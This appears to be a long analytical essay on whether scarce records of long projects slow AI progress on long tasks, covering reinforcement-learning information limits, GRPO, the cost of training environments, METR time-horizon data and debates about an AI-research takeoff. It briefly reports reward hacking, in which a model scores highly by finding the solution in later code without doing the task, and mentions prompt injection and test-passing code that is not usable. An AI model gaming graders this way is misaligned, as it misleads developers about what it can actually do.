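Other professions have records that a program could link in much the same way. Court filings, for instance, have dates and cite earlier filings, and many are public. A model could write the next brief in a case, and a grader could compare it with the one the lawyer filed. But nobody can rerun the trial to see whether the model's brief would have persuaded the judge, and the advice that shaped the lawyer's brief is confidential.

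## Learning long tasks by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can teach a model a job without a record of anyone doing it, as long as a computer can score the model's attempts. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. To practise the billing migration, a model would need an old database to move, working copies of the systems that rely on it, and a way to score the new system.

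Someone has to build the environments and tasks used in this training. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI in early 2026, describe the ones developers buy. An environment might be a copy of the rental site Airbnb with invented listings and prices. A task adds an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city for certain dates, and a grader that checks the answer. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks, and a model can attempt each task as often as the developer likes.

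### How much one score can teach

A pass-or-fail score contains very little information. The usual unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in its score is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is 50%. A model that nearly always fails learns little from one more failure. The same limit applies to an attempt of any length, so long attempts yield much less per hour:

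| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Bits per hour, one-minute attempts | Bits per hour, ten-hour attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 28 | 0.047 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 4.8 | 0.008 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.7 | 0.001 |

At the same success rate, a ten-hour attempt yields 1/600 as much information per hour as a one-minute attempt. The gap is usually wider, because models fail more often at longer tasks. Moving from one-minute tasks with a 50% success rate to ten-hour tasks with a 1% success rate cuts the information per hour by a factor of about 7,400.

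Next-token prediction has no such limit. Patel gives the example of an untrained model completing "The sky is" that gives "blue" a probability of 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. In pretraining, the model learns the right word straight away, which provides log₂ 100,000, or about 17, bits of information. In reinforcement learning, it guesses a word and learns only whether the guess was right. This provides about 0.0002 bits on average, since the guess is almost certain to be wrong.

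In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord applied this reasoning to leading models. He estimates that a model in pretraining can learn up to 16 bits from each token early on and about three later. A model attempting one of METR's tasks that take people about an hour and a half might generate a million tokens and receive a single pass or fail at the end. For a given amount of computation, reinforcement learning on such tasks would then offer roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining.

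These are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. Ord also points out that some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns from a hastily written web comment is its exact wording, which hardly matters, while the success or failure of an attempt is nearly always relevant to doing the task.

### Finding the step that mattered

A single score also doesn't show which of many steps caused the result, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method of reinforcement learning, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores. In its usual form, attempt i gets the weight

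Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

where rᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its weight is about +2.6 and each failure's weight is about −0.4. Training then applies an attempt's weight to every token the model wrote in it. If all eight attempts fail, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing.

Suppose the successful agent deleted the wrong table in its first hour and spent the second hour restoring it. Training makes both the deletion and the repair more likely. One of the failed agents may have worked for nine hours without error before making a mistake in the tenth, and training makes everything it did in those ten hours less likely.

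These errors average out over enough attempts, because sensible steps occur more often in successes than in failures, but the number of attempts needed can be very large. If an early choice raises the chance of success from 10% to 12%, detecting the difference reliably takes almost 4,000 attempts with each option. Across both options, that is about 130 hours of work if each attempt takes one minute and 77,000 hours if each takes ten hours.

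### Getting more from each attempt

Partial scores reduce both problems. Suppose a ten-hour task has ten stages, and the model has a 50% chance of completing each. If it must complete all ten to pass, its success rate is about 0.1% and the score provides about 0.011 bits of information. If the developer can start the model at the beginning of each stage and score each one separately, the ten scores provide up to ten bits, almost 900 times as much, and show which stages the model failed.

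Intermediate checks that reward the right things are hard to find. A grader that counted the tables moved by Friday would penalise the migration leader for sensibly leaving the customer table until later. Finer scores don't necessarily help either. Ord notes that a score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits of information, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

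Developers can also choose tasks that the model sometimes completes. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of including a success. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. As the model improves on the easier tasks, it starts to solve some that it used to fail every time, and the developer can drop a task once its success rate passes about 70%. Motwani and colleagues' chains of maths problems worked similarly, since each length prepared the model for the next.

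So a model may learn most of the skills for a ten-hour task from tasks that last minutes, and need ten-hour attempts only to learn the rest. How well this works depends on whether the short tasks teach what the long ones require, and on what the model could do before training.

### Scores compared with a teacher

Men and colleagues tested the effect of a model's starting ability in their crafting world. They took the models they had trained on different mixtures of good and bad demonstrations and trained each one further on short, medium or long tasks from a pool of 3,000. One version of this further training used GRPO with a pass-or-fail score.

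The other version was on-policy distillation, the DAgger-like training with a stronger teacher that had partly undone the damage from bad demonstrations. At each token the student writes, training lowers

D = Σ p(x) log (p(x) / q(x))

where p(x) is the probability the student gives to token x, and q(x) is the teacher's. D is zero when the two agree. The experiment used only the 100 tokens the student considered likeliest at each point. A student that goes wrong on its third move therefore gets a correction for that move, whatever happens later.

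The table gives the average success rate per attempt on test tasks of all three lengths.

| Demonstrations in pretraining | Practice tasks | Before practice | After GRPO | After learning from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good only | Short | 79% | 79% | 78% |
| Good only | Long | 79% | 79% | 78% |
| Equal numbers of good and bad | Short | 26% | 36% | 43% |
| Equal numbers of good and bad | Long | 26% | 38% | 41% |
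| Twice as many bad as good | Short | 15% | 23% | 34% |
| Twice as many bad as good | Middle | 15% | 15% | 34% |
| Twice as many bad as good | Long | 15% | 14% | 34% |

Both methods improved the model that had learned from equal numbers of good and bad demonstrations, but neither improved the one that had learned only from good ones. The teacher's students did better on a typical attempt, while the GRPO models were more likely to succeed at least once in eight attempts (55% compared with 47%, after practice on middle tasks). Men and colleagues attribute the students' lower rate to copying the teacher's approach so closely that their attempts became less varied.

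GRPO stopped working when the model had seen mostly bad demonstrations and practised on middle-length or long tasks. Almost every attempt failed, so GRPO had almost no successes to compare with the failures. Practising short tasks did help that model, and raised its success rate on middle-length tasks from near zero to 5%. That is still low, but practising the middle-length tasks themselves left the rate near zero.

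The teacher's method still worked with the worst starting model, but that model completed just 5% of its attempts at long tasks, compared with about 58% for models that had learned only from good demonstrations. In another experiment, the teacher used valid recipes that differed from the student's, such as making wool from cotton seed instead of a lamb. Learning from this teacher made the student worse at using its own recipes without fully teaching it the new ones.

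### Why pretraining still matters

Men and colleagues explain these results by separating planning patterns from planning knowledge. Patterns are general habits, such as working out which ingredients are missing before acting, while knowledge consists of specific facts, such as the recipe for a Quartz Solution. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning is good at selecting a useful pattern the model already has, but poor at teaching it facts.

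The information argument may explain why. Picking the best of eight patterns takes only three bits of information in principle, and a good pattern helps with every task. A recipe that combines two of 40 ingredients is one of 780 possibilities, so learning it takes nearly ten bits, and it may not help with the next recipe. A few widely useful bits can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal if pretraining has already supplied the knowledge.

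In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, training on longer problems improved the methods a model already had but produced no new ones, which fits this account. Patel similarly concludes that a model that almost never succeeds learns almost nothing from its scores, so reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model already has. He mentions one famous exception, an original move by DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. AlphaGo used a great deal of computation for its time. It also trained against itself, which kept its chance of winning near 50%, but a model learning to carry out a migration has no evenly matched opponent.

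For the migration, practice might teach a model to ask who uses a table before moving it, if it already does so occasionally. Practice would be a very slow way to teach the model accounting law or how databases work. Training on better records of long projects could also make practice more productive, because the model would start with a higher success rate.

### Building long practice tasks

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, and said $20,000 was possible but rare. A copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, but it supports many tasks. Mechanize, a company that builds programming tasks for AI developers, says one engineer typically spends about a week on each. At the $300,000 salary in its *Junior Software Engineer* advertisement, a week's pay is roughly $6,000.

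Most of the week goes into making the grader reliable. In one faulty task, the agent was supposed to submit its work to the main branch of a repository. It submitted the work to its own copy of the repository instead, and got a zero because the grader checked the original. Graders can also give scores that are too high. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by finding the real solution in a later version of the code.

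The cost of a practice task doesn't have to rise in proportion to its length, which is a large advantage over demonstrations. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, propose having models rebuild existing software. Given a detailed specification, the model has to write a program that behaves exactly like the original. The original program supplies the correct behaviour, so nobody has to write a solution. Rebuilding a small encryption tool would be a short task, while rebuilding a professional application could take people months.

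They estimate that matching the computation leading developers use for pretraining would require tasks that add up to about 10,000 years of human work. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 maths problems, which would take a person only about six years at five minutes each. If the 10,000 years are continuous effort, as the six years are, they come to about 88 million hours. That would take nearly nine million tasks of ten hours each, or 88,000 tasks of 1,000 hours. At a week of engineering per task, the ten-hour tasks would take about 180,000 working years to build and the 1,000-hour tasks about 1,800.

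That comparison is too favorable to long tasks, because a grader for a six-month project would probably take far more than a week to build. Mechanize expects its tasks to become complex enough to need teams. Engineers also have to watch agents attempt a task to find faults in its grader, so longer attempts slow each round of repairs. Barnett and colleagues, whose company sells such tasks, concede that writing thorough tests is hard and that copying software exactly is an unusual job. They doubt that copying software would teach a model high-level management.

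Rebuilding a billing program would exercise many of the programming skills needed for the migration, but an agent couldn't learn from the original program about a promise made to a customer on a call. Mechanize builds some tasks with simulated colleagues, and one of the faults it wants its tasks to catch is failing to consult them about an important design decision. An agent would need to learn something close to this before adding a cache to the invoice page. But someone has to invent the colleagues and decide what they know.

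Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that simulation can go much further than this. He argues that developers have no reliable way to tell whether a model has improved at most work outside programming. A simulated customer behaves as its designers expect, but a real one may have preferences that nobody knows until the product goes on sale. Reed concludes that models will have to learn such work by being used in the real economy. His objection is strongest for jobs like launching a product, where the result is how other people react, and much weaker for moving a database, where most requirements are known in advance.

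The evidence on the supply of training environments in 2026 is mixed. Investors gave the environment builder Bespoke Labs $40 million in July (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Some of that money buys environments, but nobody has published how much. So the market is active, and suppliers are willing to sell beyond a few American companies.

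Good environments seem harder to find. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful, and a founder said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while expanding. Their interviewees also described growing interest in long tasks, which suggests that most existing tasks were short. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses the view that developers had been training on poor environments because they couldn't get enough good ones quickly. On that view, progress should speed up once they can.

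### Why longer training tasks have not slowed progress

In spring 2026, in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, Patel asked why AI progress seemed as fast as ever, or faster, when it had been expected to slow. Longer tasks should yield less learning per unit of computation, and developers had already made the huge, cheap increases in reinforcement learning that took them from GPT-4 to o1 and o3. Patel received more than 600 essays on this and three other questions, but none of the three winning essays was about the slowdown.

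In his blog post *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, software engineer Sean Goedecke suggests that developers may be getting far more out of the same chips, largely by fixing mistakes. He cites a story that the first GPT-4 training run added up many small numbers in a format that was too imprecise. Fixing a serious bug could make up for a lot of lost efficiency, but outsiders can't tell how many such bugs remained, and a developer can fix each one only once.

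Goedecke also argues that people are bad at judging the intelligence of a system about as clever as they are, so progress may have slowed without anyone noticing. This argument is less convincing for long tasks, because METR measures time horizons by whether agents complete tasks, which doesn't depend on how clever they seem. METR still found fast progress in its November 2026 update.

Goedecke's most useful suggestion is that agents improved through traits other than raw intelligence, above all persistence. He cites an Apple study in which models failed at Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed hundreds of moves. He thinks they failed because they declined to work through so many steps, although they could do any part of the puzzle or write a program to solve it. He suspects that training on longer and longer records taught agents not to give up. Liu and colleagues' results support this, since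 their agent kept working far longer after training on pieces of long trajectories. Persistence also helps with almost any long task, so a model could learn it from relatively few bits.

*Why is AI still scaling?* attributes recent progress more to better pretraining than to reinforcement learning. It notes that several of the biggest recent improvements, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, came with newly pretrained models. It also credits better data and products such as Claude Code. The crafting-world results agree, since a better starting model helped with long tasks more than any later practice did. But the essay infers the causes from the timing of releases, and a new model usually brings several changes at once.

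Money spent on data probably contributed too. Patel has quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes much of the recent progress to billions of dollars paid to experts for questions, worked answers and environments. Redwood Research argues more generally that steady progress in AI has always consisted of many hard-won advances and would have slowed without them. Better environments may therefore have kept progress on trend rather than pushed it above trend.

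The expected slowdown may also have been smaller than it sounded. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow about 3.3-fold in a year. If the computation needed for each attempt grows at the same rate, a developer would need about 3.3 times as much effective computation each year to score the same number of attempts. Barber and Denain report that OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research was about $19 billion for 2026, roughly double the year before. More efficient training and cheaper chips would then only have to supply the remaining factor of about 1.6.

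Developers may not be able to keep increasing computation like this. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's results that matching the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computation when answering takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord expected further increases on that scale to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the estimate is based on little data and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

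None of these answers deals fully with waiting time. Developers can run thousands of attempts at once, but they must wait for the results of one round before starting the next. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI, considers this perhaps the strongest argument for slow progress. If training took 75 rounds, it would last about a month with ten-hour attempts and more than six years with month-long attempts.

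## Whether scarce data has slowed AI on long tasks

If the shortage argument is right, AI progress will slow as tasks get longer. This prediction appeared in the 2025 critique of *AI 2027*, when the best models had a time horizon of about two hours. METR has published many measurements since then.

### What the critique expected

The critique concerned the arrival of a superhuman coder in *AI 2027*, meaning an AI that does the programming in AI research at expert level but much faster and more cheaply. *AI 2027* estimated that this would require a time horizon of about ten years on HCAST, a METR collection of self-contained software tasks. It treated that horizon as equal to about six months on real projects. It dated the arrival by extending METR's trend, with a 40% to 45% probability that each doubling would come faster than the one before.

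According to the critique, larger models trained on more text produced most of the trend's rise from GPT-2 to GPT-4, while reinforcement learning and fine-tuning produced the later rise to o1. The critique argued that neither would be enough for work lasting months, which would require a model to reason over at least a million tokens. GPT-4.1 accepted inputs of that length, but its accuracy on simple recall had already fallen to 60% at 128,000 tokens. Methods that select or condense the relevant material might solve this, but training a model to use them well would require records of long work, few of which exist.

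The critique put the delay at somewhere between a few years and several decades, and came with a simulation that turns rough answers to questions like these into an estimate:

- Can developers assemble workflows from companies' existing records, or must people make new ones?
- How many examples does a model need, and how far will better training methods reduce the number?
- How much does quality matter? About a fifth of new businesses fail within a year, so many company records would show how to fail.
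- Will each more capable generation of AI need still longer records?
- Would records of programming projects also teach office work or laboratory science?

The answers were guesses, so the range shows how uncertain the delay was but is not evidence that it would happen. According to the critique, the shortage would also matter most as horizons approached months, so fast growth from two hours to a week would not refute the critique.

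### Horizons from 2025 to 2026

| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The last figure comes from Faisal (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* relays a report by The Information on METR's November update, and adds that the horizon of leading models now doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold in a year. If o3's horizon had kept doubling every seven months, the rate METR first reported, the leading horizon would have been about 12 hours by November 2026, compared with about 40 hours in a working week.

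Even forecasters who followed the measurements closely guessed too low. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

The horizons are very uncertain. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had enlarged its test set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but few were long enough to tell the best models apart. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. For the much longer tasks in the November update, METR had to estimate how long people would take.

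The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. However, if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. METR may also have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled contractors, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, their quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be even faster.

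The easy stretch that Fithian found on METR's scale doesn't explain the growth since o3 either, because it ends at about 30 minutes and all of that growth was above 30 minutes.

The data shortage has not visibly slowed the trend on tasks of up to about a week. If doublings continue every 3.6 months, the leading horizon will reach a working month in the middle of 2027 and six months in the spring of 2028, which is when the critique's prediction could be properly tested. The ten-year horizon that *AI 2027* required would arrive in the middle of 2029, more than two years after the scenario's date for a superhuman coder. But the scenario assumed that doublings would speed up, so a data shortage need not be the cause of the delay.

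An unbroken trend also doesn't show how fast AI would have improved with more data. A shortage can slow progress without changing the trend if something else makes up for it. Forethought thinks a lack of good internet text did hold progress back in 2025, and that new techniques such as reinforcement learning compensated.

### A model that ties horizons to data

A May 2026 essay on METR's chart proposes a mechanism that would link time horizons directly to data. It treats a task as a set of subtasks drawn from a large pool. An agent cannot do a fraction q of the pool, and it fails any task that contains one of those subtasks. The arithmetic is the same as in Ord's half-life model, so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69/q subtasks, but q now measures what the agent never learned to do rather than how often it makes mistakes. This interpretation fits GPT-5's record of succeeding every time on some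 tasks near its horizon and failing every time on others.

The essay then suggests that q falls as training data grows, according to a power law:

q = c × D^(−α)

D is the amount of relevant data, including practice attempts in reinforcement learning, and c and α are constants. The horizon is inversely proportional to q, so it grows as D^α. The essay doesn't estimate α. If it were 1, the horizon would grow exactly as fast as the data:

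| Growth in relevant data | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|
| 10-fold a year | 3.6 months |
| 4-fold a year | 6 months |
| 1.5-fold a year | 20 months |

The essay's guess was that developers were increasing their models' practice by perhaps tenfold a year. It predicted that this rate would fall to about fourfold as soon as 2026, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' chips. After developers had bought most of the chips available, growth would come only from better hardware, at about 1.5-fold a year. The essay therefore predicted that time horizons would start to grow more slowly "quite soon".

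Scarce data had not noticeably slowed AI on long tasks by November. The leading time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, slightly faster than the four months or so that METR had found for models of 2024 and 2025. But six months is a short time in which to detect a slowdown. If the doubling time had returned to seven months in May, the leading horizon in November would have been only about 40% lower than on the faster trend. A difference of that size could easily go unnoticed, because the top of METR's range for Opus 4.6 was more than 12 times the bottom.

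The close match between tenfold growth in practice and a 3.6-month doubling only weakly supports the model. Any two quantities that grow exponentially fit a power law, so computing power or spending would match the horizons just as well as data does. The essay acknowledges that measuring relevant data is one of the hardest parts, and that its model doesn't account for the gains from letting an agent think longer. A better test would hold computing power constant and vary the number of examples of one kind of subtask.

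### Success at real research work

In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Anson Ho warned against treating METR's test results as a measure of general ability. Time horizons depend on the field, and the same method applied to chess programs would have given horizons of a century or more. Horizons also fall steeply as the required reliability rises, as Ord's half-life model implies.

OpenAI's internal figures are a similar reason for caution. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. An agent with a 40-hour horizon should do far better, since METR's curve with b set to 1 predicts that it would complete 93% of three-hour tasks.

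Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, measured the gap at 80% reliability. METR has not tested every model, so Naam estimated the missing horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons in OpenAI's internal data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The best model of early September had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times as long as in OpenAI's data, so OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

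Some of the gap may come from tasks that no agent could have finished, for instance because it lacked access to a file, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could score above 80%. Impossible tasks might also explain why success falls so slowly as OpenAI's tasks get longer. It drops only from 80% to 46% between 12 minutes and three hours, a 15-fold increase in length, whereas METR's curve with b set to 1 would take it down to 21%. Length therefore seems to cause only some of the failures.

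Agents' success rates vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A shortage of public records doesn't explain this gap well, because several open-source projects for serving models develop their code in public, while leading companies keep their training runs secret. However, OpenAI has its own private records, and monitoring a training run may be easier than writing fast code that never fails.

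The internal figures show much lower ability than METR's tests, but not clearly slower growth. If the typical task takes three hours and b is 1, a rise from 23% to 46% means the 50% horizon grew from about 54 minutes to two and a half hours in seven months, a doubling time of less than five months. Naam finds much slower growth between June and October at 80% reliability. Both results could be right if the agents learned to do some tasks they used to fail but still made occasional mistakes on easy ones. Researchers may also have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

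OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over to AI, whereas *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on the same tasks from Epoch AI's own operations. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI set for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

### Missing records or missing grades

Work with few records is often hard to grade as well, and a developer needs a reliable grade to use reinforcement learning. A lack of data and a lack of grades could therefore each explain why AI does worse outside tests. Four kinds of work help to separate them:

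| | Results have a clear check | People have to judge the results |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful public records | Fixing a bug | Scoring a philosophical argument |
| Few public records of the process | Proving a new theorem | Designing a useful test of AI |

METR's November update included both kinds of work in the right-hand column. Newsroom America reports that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In the other task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful.

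Test design has few records and is also hard to grade, so there is no need to choose between the two causes to explain the poor results there. Philosophy is more informative because it has plenty of text, including centuries of published arguments and detailed criticisms of them. Mathematics is the reverse case, since mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out most of the work that led to them. Even so, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in May 2026 that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

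In these four cases, AI's success tracks how easily the work can be graded more closely than how many records of it exist. But four cases are very few, and developers have also spent most heavily on fields where they can check the work. The philosophy example is weaker still because critics rarely score arguments, so a model might have read a great deal of philosophy and still lack examples of the exact judgement METR asked for.

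The two causes also interact, because a developer with a reliable grader can generate training data by running a model and keeping its successful attempts. This doesn't work for choosing a research direction until someone finds out which directions were good. A shortage of human records therefore does less harm in programming than in management, even if both fields start with equally few.

METR's other work fits this account. When METR compared several domains, it found that horizons were growing exponentially, much as in software, but from very different starting levels. Most of those domains were existing benchmarks whose answers a program could score. METR also reviewed AI-written code and found that some of it passed its tests but was not ready to use. METR expects horizons for economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an AI that handles week-long programming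 tasks might handle only minutes-long tasks in some other job.

willdepue argues that records are what matters. Leading models, on this view, would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had equally complete data for them. The essay credits OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to focused collection of training text, tasks and environments. But environments come with graders, so those two successes don't separate the causes either.

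Bookkeeping would make a better test. Its results are fairly easy to check, since the accounts must balance and match the bank's records, but companies keep their books private. If AI is much worse at bookkeeping than at programming tasks of the same length, and catches up once developers buy real ledgers, that would be good evidence for willdepue's view. Existing comparisons are much cruder. Zou and colleagues' command-line model, for instance, did far better on terminal tasks than on office automation, but nobody matched the two sets for difficulty.

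### Whether missing data would draw out a takeoff

The dispute about the future mostly concerns a "takeoff", a period of very fast progress in which AI does the research that improves AI. In Transformer's account of the debate, Reed expects missing data to lengthen the takeoff by several years. Even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wore a camera and narrated their work, he argues, developers would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and learning to use such unfamiliar data would take longer still.

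Peter McIntyre, who runs the environment builder Trajectory Labs, describes a similar problem on a smaller scale. His company trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Only skilled attackers can design good tasks for this, and few are available to hire. He warns that a company will "just produce slop" if it expands too quickly.

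People on both sides use driving as an example. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars needed vastly more practice, so a far more efficient way of learning must be possible. Sceptics compare Waymo with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took decades because nobody can safely run millions of failed attempts on real roads. The two points are compatible, since a more efficient learner would need fewer hours of practice but would still have to get them on real roads.

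willdepue's answer to the shortage is to collect the data on purpose. The essay puts developers' spending with outside data suppliers at about $7 billion a year and expects it to pass $100 billion by 2030, which would mean nearly doubling every year. It proposes a census of existing data and a forecast of what AI will still do badly in 2030, so that developers can start recording that work now. They could also license private archives, buy whole companies for their data, and persuade important firms to stop deleting old files.

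The argument for spending so much is that the last missing pieces may be worth the most. An AI that can do 99% of a job still needs a person working beside it, so a dataset that supplies the final 1% could be worth far more than one that raised the figure from 60% to 61%. A reader of the essay replied that this gives the data's owners a strong reason to refuse to share it. A company whose main advantage is unwritten know-how would gain little by helping to teach it to every competitor's AI. Like Patel, the reader prefers models that learn on the job, but wants them to pass nothing back to the developer.

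Forethought argues that AI would no longer need much of this data once it invented a more efficient way to learn. Sceptics object that a method developed on computer tasks might fail in the real world. Forethought answers that learning methods transfer much better than trained models. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the same training method produced champion-level networks for both games. Similarly, the transformer, a network design created for text, also works for images and sound.

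That answer depends on AI research being automated first, and Forethought grants that a lack of data may delay this step. Skills learned through reinforcement learning still transfer only to a limited extent. If that continues, developers may have to build data for most parts of AI research, perhaps by recording researchers' screens or making environments for hundreds of different tasks. The more efficient learner couldn't help with this, because it wouldn't exist yet.

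AI companies can record their own long projects more easily than anyone could record a hospital merger, because the work takes place in their own offices and on their own computers. They can also study each failure and build a task around it. But the number of long projects is still small. A company with 1,000 researchers who each finished two six-month projects a year would get 2,000 complete records annually. That might be far too few for today's training methods, though it might be plenty for a method that learned more from each record.

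The best evidence on whether scarce data is slowing this stage comes from Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal evidence of how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

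A doubling in the speed of AI research would be surprising if a lack of data were already holding it back. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that full automation of AI research is much closer than he had thought, but he changes his mind less about whether progress would then keep speeding up. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

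Research could also double in speed mainly through gains in the parts that have the most data. Writing code and running experiments are well recorded and easy to check. Choosing which experiments to run is neither well recorded nor easy to check, and METR's failed attempt to get useful evaluations from AI suggests that models are still poor at a similar task. Reed thinks an automated researcher would be weakest at inventing new approaches, and Forethought's efficient learner would have to be a new approach.

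Forethought also expects two delays after AI reaches parity with human researchers. When AI invents a new technique, there will be no textbooks or forum posts about it to train on, as there are for the transformer. Once AI does better work than any expert, human demonstrations will no longer improve it, so it will have to make better examples itself. Forethought argues that these delays would slow every step by a similar proportion, so progress would still accelerate. For example, if three steps of 12, six and three months each took 50% longer, they would take 18, nine and four and a half months, and the total would rise from 21 months to about 32.

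That argument depends mostly on scarce data lengthening every step by the same proportion. The slowdown might grow if each new technique were further from anything people had written about. If steps that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months instead took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would last 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought expects the slowdown to end once AI learns efficiently enough to master a technique from a few descriptions, which again depends on finding that way of learning early.

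AI doesn't have to be good at every part of research to help with it. Forethought's milestone is an AI workforce that makes as much progress alone as a company's human researchers would. Thousands of fast copies of an AI with weak judgement could reach that milestone by trying many more ideas. Until then, people can keep choosing the experiments while AI runs them. Research could continue despite the gap in the data, but no faster than those people could decide what to try next.
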